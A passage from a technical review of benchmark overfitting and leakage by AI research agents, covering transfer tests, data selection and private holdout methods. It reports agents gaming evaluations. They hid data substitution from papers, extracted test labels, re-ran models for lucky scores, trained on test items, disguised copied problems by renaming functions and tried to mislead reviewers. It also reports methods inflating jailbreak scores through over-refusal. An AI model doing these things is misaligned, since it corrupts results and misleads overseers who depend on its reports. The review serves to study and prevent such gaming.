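Luo and colleagues also checked whether the systems trained on test data. They randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a test accuracy clearly above 80% or 70%, respectively, would be suspicious. Neither system trained on the test set. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the limit in five of 20 runs, with scores as high as 100%, but only because it had replaced the data with a subset or with new data of its own. These inflated scores therefore came from faulty evaluation rather than overfitting. It sometimes left this substitution out of its papers.

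Readers would struggle to tell from a finished paper that its results were selected on test scores. A language model checking for this was right 53.5% of the time when given only the paper, barely better than guessing, and 70% when also given the logs and code. The study covers only two systems, both built on language models that are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current agents. But any system that shows test results to its judge makes the same kind of selection possible.

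A newer benchmark, described in *Automating ML for Science* (2026), removes that opportunity by keeping the test set and all scoring out of the searching agent's reach. This separation followed a pilot study that found agents gaming their evaluations in four ways. A second agent runs the submitted model on the test data, and a third inspects the whole run for misconduct.

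## Whether methods found by agents work on new datasets

Hidden test scores on MLE-bench can show whether a gain was real for one competition, but not whether the agent's method would help on another problem. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that most benchmarks for research agents have this limitation. The paper's system, DiscoGen, lets an agent develop a method, such as a new loss function, on some datasets, then uses it to train new models on datasets the agent has never seen. The methods often did worse on the unseen datasets.

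### Fitting a sample and fitting a dataset

A method can score just as well on fresh items from the same source and still lose its advantage on another dataset. In that case the search has not overfitted the sample, but it has found a method that suits one dataset. Suppose the population performance of method i on dataset j is

h_j + q_i + d_ij.

Here h_j is how easy dataset j is for every method, q_i is the general quality of method i, and d_ij is how much better the method suits this dataset than its general quality would predict. The held-out score also includes an error e_ij because the test set is finite. h_j shifts every method's score equally, so it doesn't affect a method's lead over the others.

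Suppose also that q, d and e are independent and normally distributed across methods, with variances τ², ω² and σ². The method with the best score on one dataset will tend to have high values of all three. Fresh items from the same source change only e, so the expected share of the winner's lead that remains is

(τ² + ω²)/(τ² + ω² + σ²).

A new dataset changes d as well, and the share falls to

τ²/(τ² + ω² + σ²).

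With τ and ω both at 2 points and σ at 0.3, the chosen method keeps 99% of its lead on fresh items from the same dataset, but only 49% on a new dataset. Using ten times as many test items would raise the 49% by only half a point. Choosing the method by its average score on three datasets would raise it to 75%.

Protecting a reused test set cannot reveal this loss. At best, it keeps the score close to population performance on the original source, and that performance includes d.

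Fitting one dataset isn't always a mistake. *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (2026) describes agents that design models to monitor industrial machines. It distinguishes building a model for each machine from overfitting, because the agents chose designs using some units and the researchers tested them on others. But the agents also fitted how the data were collected, and their own validation could confirm only what those data showed. This may not matter to someone who needs a model for one machine, but it would to someone looking for a better training method.

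### From chat preferences to mathematics and code

In their study of April 2026, on training a strong language model with a weaker one's labels, Wen and colleagues had agents search on one dataset and then tried the results on others. Their measure was the performance gap recovered, or PGR. The research group EleutherAI gives the formula as

PGR = (student − weak)/(ceiling − weak).

The student is the strong model trained on the weak model's labels, and the ceiling is the same model trained on correct labels. If the weak model scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%, the student recovers 15 of the 20 points between the weak model and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.75. One point of accuracy changes the PGR by 0.05 here, but would change it by 0.2 if the gap were only five points. The same gain in PGR can therefore reflect different gains in accuracy on different datasets.

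The agents' task was to predict which of two chat answers people prefer. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, over 800 hours of agent time, at a cost of about $18,000.

The agents reached the PGR of 0.97 through a search guided by scores on the test set. They had no test labels, but they could submit predictions and receive a PGR as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set. In an extreme case, an agent tried many random seeds, kept the model with the best score, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process. This is worse than reporting the best seed, because chance gains can carry over from one generation to the next and accumulate. Agents also extracted some test labels through the scoring interface.

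Limiting submissions suppressed these exploits only when the limit was around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of search. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and the same exploits appeared.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports tests of two of the agents' methods on datasets the agents had not used in their search. The tasks were to judge whether solutions to mathematics and programming problems were correct. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter about double the human baseline. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's predictions from before training, which were much less accurate on code.

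These results are good evidence that the best method was more than a product of seed selection or leaked labels, since neither would help on mathematics. They don't show that its exact settings carried over, because the researchers kept the method fixed but allowed new hyperparameters for each dataset. Two methods and two new datasets are also too few to estimate a success rate reliably.

Wen and colleagues had less success at production scale, where they applied one of the top methods to chat preferences with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's training system. The method improved the held-out score by half a point, which was within noise. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical account it had reached a PGR of only 0.78 in the search. The method corrects the weak labels using the strong model's own preferences, which were too weak to help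 on the production data. The researchers suspect this was because they tried only one simple way of eliciting those preferences.

The study also found that a test on unfamiliar data can miss dataset-specific tricks. Each task had an ordinary test split and another from a different source or difficulty level. On mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it could ignore the weak model. On code, an agent grouped the solutions by which language model had written them and worked out which groups were more often right. These tricks also scored well on the unfamiliar split, because the researchers had built both splits in much the same way. Making the problems harder doesn't expose such tricks, because they don't use the content of the problems.

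### Ten alignment failures and their hidden benchmarks

The study by Chen and colleagues, published in August 2026, tested transfer more systematically. For each of ten alignment failures, agents optimized three to five benchmarks at once. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which makes it hard to win by fitting a single benchmark. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of three gaps gets 43%, compared with an ordinary average of 63%. If a method fails to improve one of the benchmarks, its overall score is zero.

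The best methods closed between 26% of the gap, on sycophancy, and 96%, on reward hacking. Chen and colleagues warn that each figure is too high because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. The benchmarks averaged about 200 test examples, so the size of this bias can be estimated. Suppose 150 equally good methods raise accuracy from 40% to 60% on each of four such benchmarks, closing a third of the gap. If their errors were independent, the best of them would appear to close about 41%. An excess of eight points would matter a lot for sycophancy but not for deception, where the best method closed 82%. Averaging over repeated searches doesn't remove the bias, because every run reports its own best score. The 85% average that Anthropic gives for several runs on deception is therefore biased in the same way.

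The methods then faced three further tests:

1. A hidden benchmark measured the same failure on different material. For power seeking, this was a new set of text-adventure games from a benchmark the agents had optimized. For hallucination it was a different dataset, and for prompt injection (instructions hidden in the data a model reads) it was a setting in which the model uses tools.
2. Petri, an open-source auditing tool, had one language model invent new scenarios and hold conversations with the trained model. A judge model scored the worst behavior from 1 to 10.
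3. The researchers applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

On the hidden benchmark, the top method from the search beat the untrained model for all ten failures. This is a weak test, but if each method were equally likely to help or harm, all ten would pass only about once in a thousand times. For the other two tests, the researchers picked whichever of the leading methods did best on the hidden benchmark, so that benchmark served as a validation set. The chosen methods kept their gains on the larger models and improved the audit scores for almost every failure. The audits are the cleanest of these tests because nobody used them to select a method.

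The audits also suggest that much of the late progress in a search may not carry over. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from the bottom, middle and top of the ranking. On deception, the untrained model had an average harm score of 7.5. A method near the middle reduced this to 5.4 and the winner to 5.7, no better within the margin of error. On prompt injection, the score fell from 8.7 to 2.5 for the middle method and 2.1 for the winner. One possible reason is that the methods fit the benchmarks. Another is that small models trained for half an hour may have a limit to how safe they can become. Chen and colleagues think the data can't distinguish these explanations from steady but slow improvement.

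The study rejected methods that clearly harmed general ability, but its tests were small enough that a drop of up to 11 to 13 points could pass. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, with drops of 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. A retitled version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), describes general capability as "largely" preserved, a qualifier the original did not include.

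#### Searching on one benchmark

Chen and colleagues ran some searches on only one benchmark to find out whether optimizing several mattered. For prompt injection, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on the benchmark used to select it. On two others that the full search would have included, it widened the gap by 12% on one and closed 2% of it on the other. They repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, with each team optimizing a different benchmark. Every team improved the score on its own benchmark, but on three benchmarks it had not searched, the average score of its winning method changed by no more than 0.03 on a 0-to-1 scale.

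The prompt-injection method did, however, close 69% of the gap on the hidden tool-use benchmark, and it would have looked general if that had been the only test of transfer. One hidden benchmark per failure is therefore weaker evidence of transfer than the ten successes suggest, and the audits are an important second check.

The jailbreak teams also found that refusing more was an easy way to raise the score. On one benchmark, methods that the researchers rejected for refusing harmless requests closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for those they accepted. Refusing everything might transfer very well to other jailbreak benchmarks, so success on new datasets is not enough to show that a method works if they all reward the same undesirable behavior.

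#### Re-runs and other cheating

A monitor read the full record of all 1,601 methods, and a second review confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent had re-run an unchanged model hoping for a higher score. One agent called it "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model" in its reasoning. In most of the others, an agent had built training data to resemble a benchmark or tried to mislead the reviewer. Only one of the 39, a lucky re-run of a method that already worked well, reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported result.

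Such a small share can't explain the main results. But the monitor could only find what showed in the agents' reasoning and actions. Even with deliberate re-runs removed, luck still affects which of the 150 methods scores best.

### GPU kernels that work only on the tested settings

A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor. It must give correct results for many settings, such as different input sizes, and a programmer can make it faster by tuning it to particular settings. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, had three language models optimize kernels for 22 scientific and cryptographic tasks. In each of 10 to 15 rounds, a model proposed a new version, which was kept if it was correct and faster overall on the measured settings, usually three. Gallego then tested the final kernel once on a setting that had not been measured in any round.

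In 53 searches, the kernel became at least 5% faster than the starting version on the measured settings. In 16 of these, or 30%, it failed to keep a 5% gain on the held-out setting or gave wrong results there. If the searches are independent, the 95% interval runs from about 20% to 44%. The failures had different causes:

| Cause of failure | Cases | Example: speedup on measured settings | Same kernel on held-out setting |
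|---|---|---|---|
| Code tuned only for the measured settings | 9 | 8.14× | 0.90× |
| Errors in code that the search never ran | 2 | 36.5× | Wrong results |
| Strategy suited to the measured sizes or data | 3 | 6.87× | 1.02× |
| No room for a speedup on the held-out setting | 2 | 1.40× | 1.01× |

In the first example, one parameter was 2 in every measured setting. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for that value and left a slow general path for the rest. The kernel was slower than the original on the held-out setting, where the parameter was 3 and the arithmetic was also different. The instructions had forbidden fixing such values in advance, but the kernel did not break this rule because it read the value while running and then branched on it.

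Another kernel slowed down in the held-out setting but had no such branch, so reading the code for suspicious conditions would not have caught the problem. Opus 4.7 had sped up a shared routine that each thread used three times in the measured settings. In the held-out setting, each thread used it 15 times, which exhausted the processor's fast memory and cut the speed to about a third of the original.

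Nobody had asked the models to exploit the benchmark. Noise can't explain the large losses, because repeated timings typically differed by less than 1%. The kernels fitted the measured settings after very few queries because the models could see the speed on each setting and write code that recognized that setting. A search that uses only accuracy needs hundreds of scores to fit thousands of anonymous test items.

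Whether this counts as overfitting a sample depends on which population the sample is meant to represent. New inputs with the same three settings would not have revealed the first kernel's failure, so its gain was real for those settings. But the benchmark was a sample of only three from all possible settings. Similarly, a single dataset used to develop a method is a sample of one from all the datasets on which someone might use the method.

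The 30% may understate the problem. Instructions for three tasks accidentally named the held-out setting, and four kernels that passed contained code written specifically for it. Gallego repeated these tasks with and without the disclosure. In the runs without it, all four kernels that had used the disclosure stopped singling out the setting. The overall pass rate hardly changed, from seven of nine with the disclosure to eight of nine without, but one kernel's speedup fell from 2.31× to 0.68×.

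Hiding the setting isn't enough if a model can guess it from a short public list, such as the standard values in a family of encryption schemes. Gallego proves a bound for this case. Suppose a program can single out at most L settings, no setting has probability above μ, and singling one out changes its score by at most a. With N measured settings drawn at random, the expected inflation is at most

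2aL√(μ/N).

If the settings come from a very large range, μ is tiny and naming them gains almost nothing. The bound doesn't cover a strategy that suits the general pattern of the data, as in the third kind of failure in the table.

The study used one type of chip and ran each combination of task and model once, so the rate is uncertain. Gallego re-ran three searches, and one reproduced its success on the held-out setting. Another, the search in the first example, again produced a kernel about 11% slower than the original kernel on the held-out setting, although the new kernel had no special path for the value 2. The third did not reproduce its original gain. The study's other 37 gains passed the held-out test, including some of 5 to 27 times on a held-out task with different arithmetic.

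### What carried over, and how far

| Search | Held-out test | Distance from the search data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best weak-to-strong method | Mathematics and code | Different subject, same kind of task | PGR of 0.94 and 0.47, against 0.97 in the search |
| Another weak-to-strong method | Claude Sonnet 4 on chat preferences | Similar task, much larger model | Half a point, within noise |
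| Alignment methods from 3–5 benchmarks | One hidden benchmark per failure | Same failure, new scenarios, subjects or format | Better than the untrained model in 10 of 10 cases |
| Prompt-injection method from one benchmark | Three other benchmarks | Same failure, different attacks or format | −12%, 2% and 69% of the gap closed |
| GPU kernels | One new setting per task | Same task | 37 of 53 gains passed |

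Similarity between subjects is a poor predictor of whether a method will work on new data. One method gave an eightfold speedup but hurt performance in a new setting of the same task, while a method for chat preferences worked almost as well on mathematics. Gains carried over when the new setting had what the method relied on, such as a strong model whose own predictions were already fairly good, but this is easier to recognize afterwards than to predict.

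Ordinary training choices can also fail to carry over to new datasets. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) followed an agent from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, and to a model about four times larger. The agent gained 0.68 points on CIFAR-10 by dropping mixup, a technique that trains on blends of two images, but gained 0.77 points on CIFAR-100 by using it. It had kept its old settings after the move and checked them only when a person prompted it to. Because the dataset and the model changed together, the reversal can't be attributed to either alone.

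An agent that keeps searching can also replace a general solution with a less general one. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), an agent running the language model Kimi K3 looked for a formula to fit some data. After about seven minutes, it had found one that explained 96% of the variation in the development data and 59% in hidden data outside the original range. As the agent kept optimizing the development score, it moved away from the formula that extrapolated best. This is one chosen example, so it doesn't show how often the problem happens.

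There is little evidence on whether methods developed by people would do better in these tests. Wen and colleagues tuned the human baselines separately for each dataset, so those scores don't measure transfer. In *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, the agents knew the research literature on well-known machine datasets, but the published methods did not transfer to new datasets either. The reassuring results on ImageNet mostly come from tests on new images that researchers collected to match the old ones, a much smaller change than moving to a new dataset.

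## Leakage through the choice of training data

A search can also fit a benchmark by selecting training text to suit it, even if the model never trains on a test item. In the earlier model of methods and datasets, this choice raises d, the fit to one dataset, but may raise q, the general quality, only a little.

### Selecting documents that resemble benchmark items

Developers discard much of the available web text before pretraining, a language model's first stage of training. They usually settle on a filter by training models on its output and comparing their benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method, benchmark-targeted ranking or BETR:

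1. The researchers take more than 14,000 examples from ten benchmarks and ten million web documents. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers.
2. For each benchmark example, they rank all ten million documents by similarity.
3. A document's score is the best rank it gets for any example. To reach the top tenth, it has to be among the 200 or so closest documents to at least one example.
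4. They train a simple classifier to recognize the top tenth, run it over the full collection of 24 trillion tokens, and keep the 10% of the text that it rates highest.

The examples came from data that the researchers did not use for the final scores. Models with seven billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, got these average scores on the ten targeted benchmarks (called Core) and on 39 others:

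| How the researchers chose the text | Core | 39 others |
|---|---|---|
| An existing quality filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| Similarity to Core | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Similarity to the 39 others | 65.0 | 46.4 |

Targeting Core gained 1.7 points on Core over the existing filter and lost 2.1 points elsewhere. Targeting the 39 others cost nothing on Core, so a broad enough set of targets seems to select generally useful text. (The 46.4 is not a clean result, because that filter used all the examples from those benchmarks.)

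Selecting text for a single benchmark did more harm. In shorter training runs, text selected for HellaSwag, a commonsense test, led to a score of only 28.7% on MMLU, a four-option knowledge test where guessing gets 25%. Text selected for MMLU led to a score of 53.0%. For five of the ten benchmarks, selecting text for that benchmark alone resulted in a lower Core average than using unfiltered text.

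This way of choosing data can pass a lot of information from the benchmark examples to the model. Specifying which million of the ten million documents belong in the top tenth takes up to 4.7 million bits. Some of that information matters, because averaging all the examples into a single target cut Core accuracy from 62.2% to 58.3%. But it appears to concern the kinds of question rather than particular test items, since accuracy was 62.4% when the researchers selected documents using the test items themselves and 62.3% when they used the training examples. The gain is therefore real for Core and would also appear on a fresh sample of Core questions.

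### Tuning the proportions of a mixture

Other methods only choose how much text to take from each source, such as code, scientific papers or web pages. In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained 512 tiny models on random mixtures of 17 sources. They fitted a regression to predict a model's loss from its 17 mixture weights, used it to score many simulated mixtures, and averaged the best 100. A model a thousand times larger, trained on this averaged mixture, scored a mean of 47.3% on 14 benchmarks, compared with 45.1% for weights chosen by people and 46.8% for general web text alone.

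This regression predicted the loss on web text and used no benchmark items. Liu and colleagues chose that target because, across 64 larger models, it tracked benchmark scores better than the loss on any other source. Choosing one of 17 sources takes about four bits of information, so the benchmarks had very little influence on the mixture.

Later versions target the benchmarks directly. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats. They tuned the weight of each topic and format in the training data to lower the loss on correct answers to MMLU and HellaSwag, again without using the test items. Tuning for MMLU gave more weight to science and technology pages, and tuning for HellaSwag gave more weight to tutorials. In a model with one billion parameters, the combined mixture raised the two targeted scores by 2.4 and 2.6 points. The seven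 untargeted benchmarks rose by 3.2 points on average, and only one fell, by 0.6. The gains thus carried over fully, on average, to the untargeted benchmarks, but these also tested commonsense or school-level knowledge, so the result is little evidence about other skills, such as coding.

*Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind the Olmo 3 models, which fits the data-mixture weights to 52 tasks in mathematics, code and question answering. With 64 sources and topics, the method improved average performance by about 12% over sampling text in proportion to the amount available. This gain was measured on the same tasks used to fit the weights, so it doesn't measure transfer to other tasks. *RegMix-D* (2026) lets the weights change at several points during training, which multiplies the number of values a search can tune.

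Even so, mixture weights carry little information. Stating 20 weights to the nearest percent takes about 72 bits, and to the nearest tenth of a percent about 133. A hundred bits could record the answers to at most 50 four-option questions, and the description-length bound would keep the error in a score on 10,000 items within six points. The labels used to train the document filter can hold almost 50,000 times as much. These counts limit how closely a model can fit particular test items, but its benchmark score can still differ greatly from its ability at other tasks, even when almost no information has leaked from the test set.

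### What the format alone is worth

This leakage is clearest with synthetic data. Developers can have a language model write training examples with the same layout and kind of answer as a benchmark. If they tell the model only the format, a 20-word description is enough, which passes on about 200 bits at ten bits a word. If the prompts include 100 benchmark items of 50 words each, they can pass on up to 50,000 bits, including topics and facts as well as the format.

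Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much familiarity with a question format can affect scores. ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag are usually scored by checking which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Scored this way, models from before and after November 2023 did about equally well for the same amount of training computation. When the researchers instead listed the options and asked the models to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag.

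On MMLU, the newer models' lead of about seven points almost disappeared when the researchers asked the same questions without the multiple-choice format. The newer models were better at multiple-choice questions, and memorized test items are an unlikely explanation for their lead.

### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use the term "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about the evaluation task during training. The term covers adding instruction data to pretraining, rewriting documents as questions and answers, and choosing data mixtures by benchmark score, as the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 did. It doesn't cover training on the test items themselves, and the researchers don't consider the practice malpractice.

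The researchers corrected for this by fine-tuning 56 base models on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 worked problems for GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics. Before the fine-tuning, newer models led older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, after allowing for training computation. Afterwards the lead was half a point on each, which was not statistically significant. The researchers also reproduced the effect by fine-tuning only some of the older models, which then led the rest by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. Fine-tuning all of the older models on the same data removed those leads.

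This may not prove that the newer models had learned only test technique. Hundreds of thousands of worked problems can teach a model mathematics as well as a format, so the correction may also close gaps in real skill. But it doesn't close every gap. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) applied it to models whose developers had filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data. After fine-tuning the models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, the researchers found no sign that an unfamiliar format explained their low scores on a test of that biology, and concluded that the models most likely lacked the knowledge.

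Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the correction to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how closely each pair of benchmarks agreed on the ranking of models. Equal fine-tuning raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76 and improved agreement for 274 of the 276 pairs. Much of the models' apparent specialization therefore reflects how well their training happened to prepare them for each test.

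The correction needs suitable training data, and its result can depend heavily on the choice. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) found that a model's accuracy on one mathematics benchmark varied by over 16% with the fine-tuning set. They instead trained models by reinforcement learning, first on a single labeled example and then on the benchmark's questions without their answers, using the model's own most common answer as the reward. In published results, fine-tuned versions of one mathematics model had scored an average of 27 points higher than the original. This lead nearly vanished under the new method, although versions that had learned from a stronger model's reasoning kept an advantage. Scores were almost the same when the researchers trained on half of the questions and tested on the other half, which suggests that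 training on the test questions caused little overfitting.

### Fair preparation or a misleading score

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training on the test task to altitude training. Runners who had trained at altitude did better at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, and the organizers did not ban the practice, so other athletes took it up. On this view, preparation for a known test is unavoidable, and the remedy is to prepare all models equally. Targeting a benchmark also makes sense when it represents the intended use. A company that needs a model to call software functions correctly has good reason to train it for that, and a function-calling benchmark then measures what the company wants. Zhang and colleagues agree that scores without equal fine-tuning are useful for judging a model that someone will deploy as it is.

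The case against this practice is that it can mislead readers, who often take an average over standard benchmarks as a measure of general ability. The BETR experiment is direct evidence that the average can stop measuring that. The model with the best Core average was the worst of the three on the other 39 benchmarks, although Core covers world knowledge, commonsense and language understanding. The mixture experiment by Wettig and colleagues had the opposite result, so the damage isn't inevitable. A developer can show whether it occurred in a given model by reporting scores on benchmarks that played no part in choosing the model's data.

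### Agents told to raise one benchmark

People have long used benchmark scores to tune training data, but agents can do it faster and with a narrower aim. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a small pretrained model, one target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on a single GPU. The agents had to carry out post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into a useful assistant. They could choose any data and method, but could not train on test items or submit a different model.

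Nearly all the agents used ordinary supervised fine-tuning and put their effort into the data and settings. Claude Opus 4.6 typically wrote three to eight or more versions of its training script per task. Agents could also score their models as they went. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 checked its progress on 150 of HumanEval's 164 problems, so it was also using the test set to guide its search.

Across seven benchmarks and four models, the best agent raised the weighted average score from 7.5% to 23.2%, while the official assistant versions of the models averaged 51.1%. Much of the gain probably came from better answer formatting. Without any training, the same models reached 18.1% when the prompt included a few solved examples and dropped the chat layout, a gain about two-thirds as large as the best agent's. Rank and colleagues expect that an agent could reach around 30% just by teaching a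 model to follow instructions and format its answers correctly.

Agents did better than professional developers at training models for function calling. One agent, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on the BFCL benchmark, compared with 67% for Google's own assistant version. Google had trained its version for many uses, while the agent trained for only one. The study tested each model only on its target benchmark, so any loss of other abilities is unknown. The 89% may also be inflated by training on test data. In other runs, the same agent repeatedly trained on BFCL's test items, apparently because the public dataset labels them "train". A language-model judge looked for such runs and gave them the untrained model's score, but it may have missed some.

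A wider audit flagged 23 cases of contamination by five agents. Some agents loaded the test set or pasted its questions into their scripts. Others used the test to design training data without copying any items. Opus 4.6 went through its model's BFCL failures by item number and wrote training data to fix each kind of mistake. Kimi K2.5 read the evaluation files of HealthBench, a test of medical advice, and wrote data to match its themes and grading criteria. This leaks much more than the test's format, because the agent learns which items its model gets wrong and what a grader rewards.

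How often agents do this probably depends on the rules and the monitoring. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no flags. Ten of the cheating methods that Chen and colleagues confirmed at Anthropic imitated a benchmark's format. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) reports that later systems have raised PostTrainBench scores, several of them by organizing the search for data. One of these, ANDES, generates synthetic data in a loop guided by diagnostic reports. If these reports describe failures on the target benchmark, each round fits the data more closely to that benchmark.

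### Why checks for copied text miss this

Developers usually look for leakage by comparing training text with test items. In a thorough recent example, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checked 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 evaluation items for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Simpler checks search only for matching strings, and *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that these miss paraphrased items and datasets derived from a benchmark.

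Renaming a function can be enough to get a copied test problem past a contamination filter. In one PostTrainBench run, before training for HumanEval, Opus 4.5 wrote a filter that removed any text defining one of about 70 functions from the benchmark. In another run, Opus 4.6 copied HumanEval problems and added "_custom" to the function names. The filter would have missed all of these copies because it matched the exact name followed by a bracket.

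Even a perfect check for copied test items would find nothing wrong with most of the data described here. Mixture weights contain no text to check. The documents that BETR selects are ordinary web pages, and even the highest-ranked are only moderately similar to the nearest benchmark example. Removing pages that overlapped with test items changed BETR's Core average by only 0.2 points. The benchmarks influenced which documents the developers kept, and checking each document separately would not reveal this.

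Held-out benchmarks can reveal the effect if they differ from the target in the topics or format that the training data favors. New questions from the same source won't reveal it, because the model really has become better at that kind of question. A benchmark on other subjects can reveal a narrow choice of topics, as the 39 extra benchmarks did for BETR. It can't reveal training on a format that it also uses, so a model drilled on multiple-choice questions may appear to have improved generally on a dozen multiple-choice tests. Asking the same questions in another format distinguishes general improvement from practice with the format, as it did for ARC and HellaSwag. These checks work only if the person or agent choosing the data doesn't see the results.

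## Coarser and noisier feedback from the held-out set

An agent can't search without seeing some results, but it may not need exact scores. A server that keeps the held-out labels secret can round the scores it returns, add noise to them or withhold some. The agent then learns which candidates are good but learns little about individual test items.

### Why private answers prevent overfitting

The strongest guarantees come from differential privacy, a set of methods for publishing statistics about a group without revealing any one person's data. Let S and S′ be two held-out sets that differ in a single item. A randomized scoring method A is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible answers,

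P(A(S) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · P(A(S′) ∈ O).

When ε is 0.01, replacing one item changes the probability of any answer by no more than about 1%.

Suppose an agent sees only differentially private answers and then picks a candidate. If a fresh item had replaced one held-out item from the start, the agent would have picked each possible candidate with almost the same probability. Its choice therefore can't suit the held-out item much better than it suits the fresh one. Averaged over all items, the chosen candidate's expected held-out score is at most e^ε times its expected population performance. With scores between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.01, the held-out score exceeds population performance by at most about 0.01 on average.

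The agent can use private answers in any way, including to write new code, without weakening the guarantee. But each query adds its ε to the total. One item can change an average over n items by at most 1/n. Adding Laplace noise of scale b therefore makes an answer private with ε = 1/(bn). On 10,000 items, noise with a scale of one percentage point gives ε = 0.01. After 100 such answers the total is 1, and the bound allows a held-out score 2.7 times the population performance. Dwork and colleagues also use a sharper rule, under which the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of queries, but the guarantee has a small chance of failing.

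### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues' method, Thresholdout, adds little to this total as long as the training set already gives a good answer:

1. The operator of the server sets a threshold, a noise level and a budget.
2. For each candidate, the server computes the average score on the training set and on the held-out set.
3. If the two averages differ by less than the threshold plus some random noise, the server returns the training average.
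4. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out average with noise added and subtracts one from the budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the server stops answering.

The analyst could have computed the training average without the server, so receiving it reveals only that the two averages are close. The number of queries can therefore grow exponentially with n, as long as fewer than about n² of them expose overfitting.

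The constants in the theorem are so large that keeping 1,000 answers within ten points, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten, would take about 17 million held-out items. Giving each query its own fresh items would take only about 530,000 in total. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the settings in their proof for direct use, and they tested the method with much looser ones.

In their experiment, the analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes. The labels were coin tosses, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and a magnitude of at least 0.01 in each. The classifier then predicted each label by a vote of the 500 kept attributes with the strongest training correlations.

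With an ordinary held-out set, the classifier scored over 63% on both the training and the held-out data. About 500 attributes pass the filter by chance, and their average correlation on the held-out data is about 0.015. A majority vote among them should therefore be right on about Φ(0.015 × √500) = 63% of the held-out examples. The majority vote over random labelings works the same way.

With Thresholdout, the same procedure produced essentially no overfitting to the held-out set, and the reported accuracy was off by at most about four points. The threshold was 0.04, while an attribute's correlations in the training and held-out sets typically differ by 0.014. The analyst therefore received the training value for nearly every attribute and learned almost nothing about the held-out examples. In a second version, 20 of the attributes had a weak real link to the label, and the analyst still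 found a good classifier.

### Using Thresholdout with research agents

Large models often score far better on their training data than on new data, and this gap would quickly use up the budget. Suppose an agent's image classifiers correctly classify every training image and 95% of new ones. With a threshold of four points, nearly every query would use some of the budget, even if the search had not overfitted the held-out set. A budget of 100 would last Karpathy's agent about seven hours. Language models trained only once on each text are probably an exception, because they have little chance to memorize it.

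A second validation set can solve this problem. Dwork and colleagues note that their theorem holds wherever the first estimate comes from, so an open validation set can replace the training set. The agent queries the open set freely, and the server compares each score with the score on a guarded set. With 10,000 items in each set and candidates that are 90% accurate, the two scores typically differ by about 0.4 percentage points by chance. The difference would rarely exceed a two-point threshold until the search had overfitted the open set.

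After that, candidates built on the overfitted one would tend to inherit the gap and use more of the budget, so the operator would know that the open set needs replacing. But as long as the scores agree, the agent sees only the open score, which could still be nearly two points too high. This arrangement can detect serious overfitting, but it can't confirm the gains of a few tenths of a point that agents make late in a search.

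Thresholdout also assumes scores between 0 and 1, which rules out bits per byte unless the operator caps it. A companion method, SparseValidate, avoids this restriction by answering only yes-or-no questions about the held-out set. It limits both the number of questions and the number of "yes" answers, and it counts possible histories in the same way as the one-bit experiment by Bertran and colleagues.

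### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competition leaderboards, which need an accurate score only for the best submission so far. This more modest goal lets the method avoid the limit of about n² accurate answers. It works with the error on the held-out set, where lower is better, and a step size η:

1. If a submission's error is lower than the best displayed error by more than η, the server rounds it to the nearest multiple of η and displays it as the new best.
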